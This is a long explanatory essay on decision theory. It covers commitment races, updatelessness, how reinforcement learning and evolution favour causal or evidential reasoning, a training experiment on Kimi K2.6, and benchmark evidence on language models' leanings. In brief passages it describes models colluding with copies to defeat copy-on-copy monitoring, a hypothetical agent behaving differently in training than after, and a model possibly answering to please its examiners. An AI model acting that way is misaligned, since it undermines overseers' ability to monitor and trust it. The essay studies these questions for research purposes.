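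She says the same about priors. An agent does well in the kinds of world that its prior favours, and no prior is best in every kind. Kosoy compares choosing a prior to choosing a programming language for measuring how simple hypotheses are. She expects that some general class of priors is right, but that no single prior in it is uniquely correct. Dai would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior turned out to be subjective or arbitrary.

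### Commitment races

If choosing a policy early is an advantage, choosing it earlier may be a bigger one. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and it will give in to credible threats itself. In Chicken, it can win by visibly throwing its steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver's best option is then to swerve.

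The order in which agents learn about each other matters more here than the order in which they act. If you can predict what I will do, my policy may influence you even though I act second. An agent that works out the other's policy before settling its own will adapt to it, so each agent has a reason to commit before thinking too carefully about the other. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once.

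If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, a standard formula for dividing gains between two parties. The other uses another formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Each commits before meeting the other. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

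Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to see this coming and make unwise commitments. They have a reason to think for longer, but they also have a reason to commit before the others do, and the second reason may lead them to act before they understand the danger. An agent that can edit its own code can bind itself much more firmly than a person can. Kokotajlo says that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he could not make the resolution binding. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and he presents his argument as a case for studying them.

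### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent that commits itself early may not have thought of every possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, uses a game of Chicken between Alice and a perfect predictor to show what can go wrong. The predictor moves first and Alice sees its move. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it expects her to go straight whatever it does, so Alice plans to always go straight.

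But the predictor might be crazy and go straight regardless. If Alice's prior probability of this is *c*, always going straight is worth −10*c* to her, and swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1. She should therefore plan to swerve if *c* is above 0.1.

Suppose the idea of a crazy predictor has never occurred to Alice. She commits to going straight, sees the predictor go straight, and only then realises it might be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to the original plan. An open-minded one asks what prior she should have started with if she had thought of this possibility, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides she should have given the two types of predictor equal weight, going straight is worth −5 under her new prior and swerving −1, so she swerves.

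The predictor's move made her think of a new hypothesis, and she went back and added it to her prior instead of updating on the move in the usual way. The method still needs some principle for assigning the new probabilities, and Macé and colleagues leave that question open.

Open-mindedness can leave Alice open to exploitation. A normal predictor can foresee that going straight will give her the idea of a crazy predictor and make her swerve, so it goes straight and she gets −1. If she were closed-minded, it would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They would accept the exploitation, because Alice's only safe policy is to go straight, and that now looks worse to her than swerving.

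They also admit that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Keeping an open mind may take more computation and may lead the agent to beliefs it would not endorse now. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to predict and so take it more seriously. Open-minded updatelessness could therefore lack the stability that made updatelessness attractive.

Demski defends open-mindedness by arguing that people don't know exactly what their priors are or should be. Someone still working this out should not act on her first guess forever. He considers a rule under which an agent eventually updates on every fact, but slowly. If the mugger kept returning about the same coin, the agent would pay for a while and then stop.

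He also sketches a way for the possible worlds to bargain. Suppose the predictor will come five times, each payment costs $100 on tails and earns $10,000 on heads, and the agent starts with $500. An agent that maximises expected money pays all five times. An agent that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds pays twice, which leaves it with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, because any other number of payments gives a smaller product. *Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) develops the bargaining idea into a definite proposal, in which the hypotheses in the agent's prior bargain over its policy. The fallback is the policy the agent would follow if it updated, and the agent maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback.

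### Following a plan that nobody made

All these theories require an agent to choose as if she lacked information she now has. If she chose a plan before the coin landed, she may feel that she should keep to it. But suppose she first heard of the predictor when it told her that the coin had landed tails and asked for $100. She had made no plan or commitment, so it is unclear why she should pay.

The argument from self-modification does not help here, because CDT and EDT agents that have already seen tails would not modify themselves to pay. The agent may never even have held the 50% prior. Demski notes that descriptions of the counterfactual mugging often begin after the coin has landed, so anyone applying UDT must construct an earlier perspective from which the result was still unknown.

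*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats following the earlier plan as something like cooperating with your past self, and places this consideration outside decision theory. This makes it easier to understand why someone would pay if she had a plan and values keeping to it. But if she never considered the matter, a supporter of UDT has to claim that she should do what she *would* have planned if asked in time.

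She can reject that claim if she cares only about what happens in the actual world. Dai finds this attitude puzzling, because someone who holds it would still sometimes want to bind her later self, who knows more about the actual world than she does. But before a toss, being disposed to pay may bring her $1,000, whereas after tails it can only cost her $100. So she can consistently bind herself to pay before the next toss and still refuse to pay for this one.

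## Do learning and competition select for one decision theory?

Few agents choose their own decision theory. Most acquire one through training or through competition that eliminates less successful agents. In several simple cases that researchers have worked out, the decision theory these processes favor depends on what they reward. If they always favored the same one, that would be another argument for convergence, and it would not depend on what an agent wants to become.

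### Choices that are still best once you expect to make them

Many learning programs end up making what philosophers call ratifiable choices, which are choices that are still best once you take for granted that you will make them. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey introduced the idea because Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the act with the highest conditional expected utility is not always the one to choose.

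In Newcomb's problem, someone who expects to take one box would still get another $1,000 by taking both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable because the $1,000 is worth taking even if the opaque box is empty. Jeffrey hoped that requiring choices to be ratifiable would make EDT agree with CDT, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later conceded that it does not always do so. Joyce argues that the reasons for wanting a ratifiable choice are themselves causal.

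In Death in Damascus, where Death waits in whichever city he expects the man to choose, neither staying nor fleeing to Aleppo is ratifiable. Suppose that surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, whichever city the man is in, and that he goes to Aleppo with probability *p*. Death knows *p* but not the outcome of the man's randomising, and he goes to Aleppo with the same probability. Fleeing is then worth 10(1 − *p*) and staying is worth 10*p*. If the man is sure to flee, staying looks better, and if he is sure to stay, fleeing does. The two are equally good only when *p* is one half, so tossing a coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, because it gives him a one-half chance of surviving and any other value of *p* gives him a lower one.

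Philosophers disagree about whether the coin solves the man's problem. Arntzenius and Joyce both accept that rational deliberation can end in a set of probabilities instead of a decision, and that the man may regret the resulting act. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the act's rationality, but Joyce does not.

### What a reward learner settles on

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that bring high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the reward depends both on the action the program takes and on its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. The paper's everyday example is a self-driving car. If the car drove cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers would not know which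 days those were, and it would have fewer accidents while losing little time. But if it always drove cautiously, other drivers would learn this and cut in front of it.

They consider value-based learners, which are programs that keep a running estimate of the reward from each action. Such a program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*, where *p* is the program's own probability of one-boxing. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the second box is worth 5. One-boxing therefore brings 10*p* on average, and two-boxing brings 10*p* + 5. Weighted by how often the program takes each action, its average reward is 5 + 5*p*.

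The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But whatever *p* is, the program's two-boxing rounds pay 5 more than its one-boxing rounds, so it learns to two-box more often. The predictor then fills the box less often. If the program's behavior converges, it ends up taking both boxes and earning 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, at least in the situations the learner keeps meeting. The proof requires that the learner eventually take only the actions with the highest estimated values, and that those estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to.

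To see why, suppose a program settled on a policy that took an inferior action one time in ten. Since its policy would hardly be changing any more, the environment's response would hardly change either, and the program's estimates would approach the true values under that policy. It would then rank the inferior action lower and stop taking it, so it could not have settled on that policy. If an action it never normally took were better, it would discover this through its occasional experiments and switch to it. The accuracy condition holds for several standard learning methods if the program never stops experimenting, adjusts its estimates at suitable rates, and faces an environment that responds smoothly to its policy.

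A ratifiable policy always exists in such an environment, but it can be very bad. In another of their examples, both actions give a reward of −100(*p* − 0.5)², where *p* is the probability of the first action, and the first action gives 1 more. The best policy sets *p* at 0.505 and gets about 0.50. But the first action is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which gets −24. There can also be several ratifiable policies of different quality. In one game, a program plays against an opponent with the same policy, and they get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, although always choosing *a* gets twice as much.

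Some learners never converge on a policy. One common kind takes the action it rates highest nearly all the time and experiments with a small probability that shrinks towards zero. It cannot converge in Death in Damascus, because it never mixes the two cities evenly. Another kind gives each action a probability that rises with the action's estimated value. In a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, this learner reliably found the best policy, which is to flee two thirds of the time, as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem in which such a learner cannot converge, because whenever it comes close to the only ratifiable policy, it learns to move away. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good, their simulated learners kept switching between the three moves.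 Bell and colleagues suspect that convergence is impossible there but have not proved it.

The result for Newcomb's problem depends on the program continuing to experiment and on the predictor knowing only the program's probabilities. If the program stops experimenting, it may never discover that two-boxing pays more, so it can keep taking one box forever. If the predictor instead forecasts each act, including the random experiments, with a fixed accuracy, then a full box accompanies one-boxing more often than two-boxing, and an ordinary learner will one-box.

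This explains an apparent conflict with *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld 2018), which shows that an agent that repeats the acts that high rewards have followed in similar problems ends up acting as EDT recommends. Such an agent compares the average reward that followed each act. Those averages favour taking one box when the predictor foresees the acts themselves, but two when it knows only a fixed policy, because the acts then give no further evidence about what is in the box. Kosoy goes further, arguing that it is a mistake to study decisions separately from learning at all, because a model of the world has meaning only together with a method for learning such models.

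### Training a language model against its copies

Developers usually train language models by adjusting the probabilities of whole answers directly, a method that Bell and colleagues left for later work. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported an experiment with this kind of training on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The experiment tested whether a model that learned to defect against its copies would also come to favour CDT in abstract discussion.

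In their version of the dilemma, two copies get 1 point each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Cooperating therefore amounts to paying 1 point to give the other copy 2. Against copies that cooperate with probability *p*, the two acts are worth

- cooperating: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1,
- defecting: *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*.

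Defecting scores 1 point more than cooperating for every *p*. But a model playing against itself scores *p* on average, so it does best if it always cooperates. The two calculations differ because a change in the model changes both players. Each extra act of cooperation takes 1 point from the copy that cooperates and gives 2 to the other. Training compares answers while treating the rest of the group as fixed, so it counts only the 1-point loss.

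The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors and averages about 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 1.6. The gap is slightly more than 1 because no answer plays against itself. The group's average is 0.75. Training makes answers that score above this average more likely and those below it less likely, so the model learns to defect. If all 16 answers make the same choice, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them, even if they all cooperate.

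The training used 32 prompts and ran for 70 steps, by which time the model's behaviour had stopped changing. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "twin". In one of them, two market stalls run by copies of the same model must each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. The model still recognised the dilemma. In one answer sampled at the first step, it began with the dominance argument for slashing the price, then reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice, and held the price.

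When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. Kimi also answered 130 questions from DTBench, a decision-theory benchmark. On 24 of these, its answer moved from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it moved the other way. One answer went from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing with CDT. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had favoured EDT alone switched.

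The 24 questions included 3 about dilemmas against copies, 7 about predictors, 8 about several parties and 3 about stag hunts, which are games where cooperation pays only if others join in. Only 3 were abstract, and the two answers that moved towards EDT were both to abstract questions. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the training changed the model's answers to other practical problems, but the evidence for a change in its abstract opinions comes mainly from the direct question.

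The new opinions also depended on the wording. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But it never said yes, before or after training, when asked whether the forum LessWrong, many of whose users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma. On a benchmark question that mentions a survey of the forum's users, only 25.4% of answers favoured CDT after training, up from 11.8%.

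It is not obvious that the training rewarded CDT in particular. Two readers who discussed the experiment thought FDT should recommend defecting in that set-up too, presumably because an answer earns its reward by doing better than the rest of its group. An evidential agent may also defect, depending on what it knows about itself. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if

P(copy cooperates | I cooperate) − P(copy cooperates | I defect) > 1/2.

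An agent that is sure it either always or never cooperates, but doesn't know which, has a difference of 1, so it cooperates. If it considers every rate of cooperation between 0 and 1 equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate of the copy's rate to 2/3 and defecting lowers it to 1/3. The difference is 1/3, so it defects. If it knows its exact rate, its act gives it no evidence, and it also defects. Eells answers the kitten problem similarly, arguing that an agent that can already feel the urge learns nothing from petting the kitten.

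So several theories can agree with what the model learned to do. Kimi may have moved towards CDT because the most familiar argument for defecting is a causal one, and training made answers containing that argument more likely. Training would then have changed the model's opinions, but this would give no reason to think that success in the training environment requires CDT.

Another reader objected that the method had failed because it lowered the model's average reward. The researchers replied that existing theory predicts this fall, and that the trained model does better than the original *against the same opponent*, which is what such methods are designed to achieve. Both sides are right about the arithmetic. Whether the method failed depends on whether the developer wanted a good reply to fixed opponents or a good result for all the copies together.

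The researchers say the experiment shows that the effect is possible. They chose a very simplified environment to make it easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train their products on problems that so closely resemble a twin dilemma. Ordinary training with several agents might push towards CDT much more weakly, but there could be far more of such training. The researchers have no good estimate of the overall effect, and they say training a model directly towards a preferred decision theory might easily override it.

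### Changing what gets scored

Small changes to the scoring reverse the result. With the same payoffs, a developer could compare the following:

| What the training compares | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|
| One answer's points, with the other answers fixed | −1 |
| Both players' total points, with the other answers fixed | +1 |
| One player's points, when both copies use the same random numbers and so act alike | +1 |
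| A whole model's average against exact copies of itself | +1 for always cooperating instead of never |

In the second row, an answer that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so the total rises by 1. The researchers expect that companies already use a similar scheme when they train groups of AI agents to work on a shared task. An ordinary causal agent would cooperate under this scheme because it now cares about the total, so the scheme need not change the agent's decision theory.

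The last row describes evolution strategies, a training method that makes slightly altered versions of a model, scores each one and shifts the model towards those that did well. If each version plays against its own copies, one that cooperates 60% of the time averages 0.6 and one that cooperates 40% of the time averages 0.4, so the method favours more cooperation. Bell and colleagues likewise note that learners which assign values directly to policies usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

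Scoring whole policies can also favour behaviour that EDT rejects. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds you stranded in the desert and takes you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once you are there. An evidential agent that has reached town already knows it is safe, so it keeps its money. But a model that would pay gets rescued more often, so a reader of the Kimi experiment expects evolution strategies to produce models that pay, which is the policy UDT recommends.

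The person or program that assigns the rewards can also affect what an agent chooses. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made and bases the score on that, the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory, and a CDT agent takes both boxes.

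Now suppose the overseer sees only the choice and must estimate the money. An overseer who uses ordinary conditional probabilities scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. The agent's choice *causes* this score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. An overseer who uses causal probabilities scores two-boxing higher, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes. The same agent can therefore behave according to either theory, depending on what the overseer observes and how she calculates the score.

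### Evolution, and who meets whom

Evolution also rewards whatever does well, but it works on populations. Strategies that earn more leave more copies of themselves, and no individual has to calculate anything. In Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, the argument is that Jeffrey's theory, the classic form of EDT, provides the right framework when strategies do not meet at random. A strategy B then has an average fitness of

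Σ P(A | B) × fitness of B against A,

where the sum runs over the strategies A that it may meet, and P(A | B) is the share of B's encounters that are with A. This is Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of an act, with encounters in place of outcomes.

With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, cooperators do better than defectors if the percentage of their encounters that are with cooperators is more than 50 points higher than it is for defectors. This is the same condition as for the evidential agent. If cooperators meet other cooperators 80% of the time, for example because relatives live close together, and defectors meet them 20% of the time, cooperators average 0.6 and defectors 0.4. If everyone meets at random, both types meet the same mix and defectors earn 1 point more.

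In Dai's puzzle, agents meet at random in a population of 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents. The puzzle can be extended to many generations. If *u* is the share of UDT agents, they earn 2*u* by cooperating, while the CDT agents earn 2*u* + 1. The CDT agents therefore multiply until they make up half the population. At that point the UDT agents would do as well by all defecting, and once they switch to defecting, neither type has an advantage.

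In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020), agents can recognise one another. The population begins with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect, with the defectors representing CDT. Each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. This is the same game as in the Kimi experiment, with each payoff multiplied by 3 and then increased by 4.

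In the simulation, 10,000 agents play 100 games per generation. Before each game, an agent receives a signal of its opponent's type, which is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate if the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation, they earn an average of 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. After each generation's games, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. In addition, 0.1% change to a random type. The FDT agents take over. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs.

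They do so because defectors are at a disadvantage in Topper's simulation, where FDT agents usually notice a defector and refuse to cooperate with it. In the Kimi experiment, by contrast, an answer that defects faces the same opponents as one that cooperates.

FDT agents benefit from cooperating only if the signal is accurate enough. Suppose the unconditional cooperators have died out, the other two types are equally common, and the signal is right with probability *s*, with errors split evenly between the two wrong types. An agent that receives an FDT signal should then believe with probability 2*s*/(1 + *s*) that it faces another FDT agent, which itself receives the right signal with probability *s*. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 3, but raises it by 6 if the other agent cooperates by the same rule, so it is worthwhile when 2*s*²/(1 + *s*) is above one half. The threshold for *s*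 is about 0.64, close to the 0.65 at which Topper saw FDT begin to win. With a weaker signal, FDT agents always defect and do exactly as well as CDT agents.

Topper also reports that FDT can invade a population that is mostly CDT, but this result depends heavily on mutation. Without mutation, a population that started with about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent kept that ratio. With mutation, FDT eventually took over, although FDT agents began to cooperate with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then both types defected and received the same payoff, so selection could not favour either. Mutation would still have brought their numbers closer together, because it converts more agents from the common type than from the rare one.

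The simulation also leaves out agents that give a false signal. In a population of FDT agents with a 90% accurate signal, each earns an average of 6.7. A defector that gave off FDT's signal would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Such defectors would spread, and the signal would gradually lose its value. Topper points out that people partly reveal their intentions, and mentions the hypothesis that the need to detect and conceal lies drove the evolution of human intelligence. But if detection and concealment both improve, it is hard to say which type of agent will do better.

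In a second simulation, each agent faces the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small box holds 1,000. A predictor with 99% accuracy puts 10,000 in the large box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing both full. FDT agents take only the large box when both are full and average 9,910, while CDT agents take both and average 1,100. FDT quickly takes over, even if the population begins with only CDT agents. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated three of six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate or the prizes are too similar, FDT agents also take both boxes, and the two types earn the same.

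Topper left out EDT, but an EDT agent that can see both full boxes also takes both, so it would do as badly as the CDT agents. Skyrms's formula therefore does not imply that evolution produces followers of EDT. When others respond to an agent's whole disposition, selection favours the best disposition, even if it leads to an act that both EDT and CDT reject.

Topper's third game gives weaker evidence. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come close to two thirds of the average. A third of the players choose at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. In the first round the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. But the CDT agents miss only because Topper has them ignore the other CDT agents when they estimate the average. CDT doesn't require this. A causal agent can predict that others who reason as she does will give the same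 answer, as long as she doesn't think her guess affects theirs. If the CDT agents reasoned this way, both types would guess 20, which would be exactly right. Topper acknowledges that his model of CDT is rather shallow here.

Selection can also work on whole groups. If two separate populations play the Kimi game, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%, their members average 0.8 and 0.2 points respectively. The first population may therefore grow faster and displace the second, even while defectors become more common within both. A reader of the Kimi experiment suggested that competition between model families could favour EDT in this way, if the models that cooperate best with their own copies become more widely used. The outcome depends on how quickly groups replace one another compared with how quickly defectors spread within them.

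### Why greater capability does not fix the result

These differences need not disappear as agents become more capable, because a more capable learner is better at finding whatever its training rewards, and the examples reward different things. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that experiments too little may keep taking one box and earn 10. A more thorough learner discovers that two-boxing always gives 5 more, switches to it and ends up with 5. If the same learner compared whole policies, being more thorough would lead it to one-box.

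A capable agent that understands how its training works might also get the best available score whether it follows FDT or CDT, so its performance in training would not reveal which theory it follows. Suppose an FDT agent knows that it is scored by comparison with a fixed group of answers. It can defect during training to get a higher score, then cooperate with its copies after training, when nobody is comparing them. A CDT agent trained on the total score would cooperate during training, but it might defect later if it then cared only about its own points.

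## Do more capable language models lean toward one theory?

Researchers can test whether agents that reason better also agree more about decision theory by giving the same Newcomb-like problems to language models of very different ability and comparing their answers. So far, the more capable models tend to reject CDT's answers, but it is much less clear which theory they favour instead, or why.

### A test in two parts

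Most of the data come from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of them, and a second expert checked every answer. The 407 questions with agreed answers test whether a model understands the theories, for example by asking what CDT would recommend in some situation. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answers.

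*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, got 98% of the first part right, making about eight mistakes in 407 questions. This skill is narrow, because a student can work out what CDT and EDT each recommend without knowing which is right. Cooper and colleagues also test how well models judge philosophical arguments, including some about decision theory, by comparing the models' ratings with experts' ratings. Even the best models still fall well short of the highest possible score on that test.

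Oesterheld and other researchers found in 2024 that models with higher scores on the first part of DTBench chose EDT's answers over CDT's more often on the second. In August 2026, the benchmark's developers reported how strongly a model's rejection of CDT's answers correlates with its score on the first part, its score on a more general ranking called TextArena, and its release date. A correlation of 1 would mean the models lie exactly on a rising straight line.

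| Developer | DTBench, first part | TextArena | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 (flagship models) |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The correlation between scores on the first part and attitude is 0.8 across all developers and 0.78 without Anthropic, so the trend isn't limited to Anthropic's models. It is much tighter among them, though, with scores on the first part accounting for about 94% of the variation in attitude, compared with about 30% among OpenAI's models. Anthropic's newer flagship models are also its more capable ones, so these figures can't separate the effect of greater ability from the effect of anything else that changed over the same period.

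A trend like this could appear even if every model had the same attitude. Suppose all models choose EDT's answer when they understand a problem and otherwise guess between two options. A model that understands half of the problems would then choose EDT's answer 75% of the time, and one that understands 98% would choose it 99% of the time. To test this explanation, the developers grouped the comprehension and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's general ability still predicted its attitude to a scenario after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario. This counts against the idea that better comprehension explains the whole trend, although a few questions can only roughly measure how well a model understands a scenario.

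### Anthropic's own results

Anthropic has also run the benchmark and reports the results in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* recounts the results in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, which again lie close to a straight line. But Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, repeats the finding. It also reports that Anthropic's models understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often when allowed more computation before answering. This is better evidence than a comparison of different models, because a model's training stays the same however long it thinks. DTBench results for the most recent models were too noisy to show much about whether longer thinking has the same effect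 on their attitudes. Those models improve little on the benchmark's first part when they think for longer.

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list no decision-theory evaluation in their contents. Anthropic ran one earlier because models that favour EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

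### EDT or a relative of it?

DTBench records whether an answer matches EDT or CDT and has no separate score for FDT or UDT. FDT and UDT give the same answer as EDT on most of the questions, so a trend towards any of the three would produce much the same scores.

In the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, members of the benchmark's team explain that they included very few problems like the smoking lesion because supporters of EDT deny that EDT recommends giving up smoking in realistic versions. Updateless theories disagree with ordinary EDT on a few of the benchmark's problems, including Parfit's Hitchhiker, the counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. The team tentatively plans to add more of these and to measure updatelessness separately. Separating FDT from an updateless version of EDT would be harder, and one member of the team doesn't know of any case where the two clearly differ.

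When asked directly, models usually name FDT or UDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers, though Fable often added that it liked the whole family of similar theories. When Kimi K2.6 favored a theory other than CDT, it was mostly FDT or UDT, even before its training against copies.

Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5's answers fit this preference. It found 102 transcripts in which the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT and CDT recommended the same answer and EDT a different one, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times. Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be towards FDT.

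Twelve cases is a small sample, and Anthropic had no expert labels to show whether Mythos 5 was right about what FDT recommends. In one transcript, the problem was a version of XOR blackmail in which paying costs $100 million and the scandal costs $150 million. Mythos 5 identified it as a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, noted that they favour refusing, and wrote that the expected answer was "No". It may have been giving the answer it thought the examiner wanted, and Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested could have influenced the result.

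FDT explains less about where Opus 4.7 departs from EDT. A member of the benchmark's team found 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, excluding questions that also test something else. On 13 of them, EDT, FDT and updateless EDT all recommend the same answer, so following FDT can't be the reason. In an earlier run, for example, Opus 4.7 agreed that Newcomb's problem shows it can be bad for you to be rational, which is what a two-boxer would say. Only 2 of the 17 were questions where updateless theories disagree with ordinary EDT, but the benchmark has so few such questions that 2 might be a sizeable share of them.

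The questions that test something else probably make models look slightly more inclined toward CDT than they are. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn its user when it notices that a program she has written will learn to behave as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, but someone who prefers EDT could also think the assistant has no duty to warn her.

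### Boxes, cigarettes and a smaller prize

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion distinguish the theories better together than either does alone. In an informal test in early 2026, seven models from different companies all took one box in Newcomb's problem: Gemini 3, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.2. Six of them then chose to smoke, all with very high confidence except Kimi, while Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer. Neither CDT nor a simple application of EDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking. FDT does, but so does EDT if one accepts Eells's argument about people who can already feel the urge, so the test can't show that the models follow FDT.

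The tester also asked whether the models would change their answer to Newcomb's problem if the opaque box held at most $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected values under EDT are now

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 = $991,
- two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.

EDT therefore recommends two boxes, as does FDT if the predictor works by modelling the agent's reasoning. One-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, as a consistent follower of EDT or FDT would here, and Gemini became much less confident in one-boxing. Grok worked out roughly the figures above but still took one box, which neither theory supports. It may simply have repeated a familiar answer.

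This was a small test, and the tester warned that asking for "personal" answers may have influenced the models. In another informal test, Fable 5 took two boxes in Newcomb's problem under the default wording, but one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Fable 5 had named FDT 100 times out of 100, and one-boxing is FDT's best-known recommendation. The theory a model names therefore isn't a reliable guide even to its answers to hypothetical problems.

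### What models do when the other player is similar

A game gives somewhat better evidence than a questionnaire, because the model has to choose a move. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a single prisoner's dilemma, telling them how similar they were to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. A selfish CDT agent would defect at every level of similarity, while a selfish EDT agent would cooperate once the similarity was high enough.

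Six models behaved roughly like the EDT agent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o, a much older model, mixed the two moves at every level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

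The point at which an EDT agent should switch to cooperating depends on what "80% similar" means. In Soares and Fallenstein's dilemma, the payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. If the similarity *s* is the probability that both players make the same move, the threshold for cooperating is again 75%. But a model could also take *s* as the probability that the other player copies its move, and assume that the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting 1, so the threshold is 50%. Kundu and colleagues tested similarity in steps of ten points, so an EDT agent would switch at 80% on the first reading and 60% on the second, which are the ends of the range they observed.

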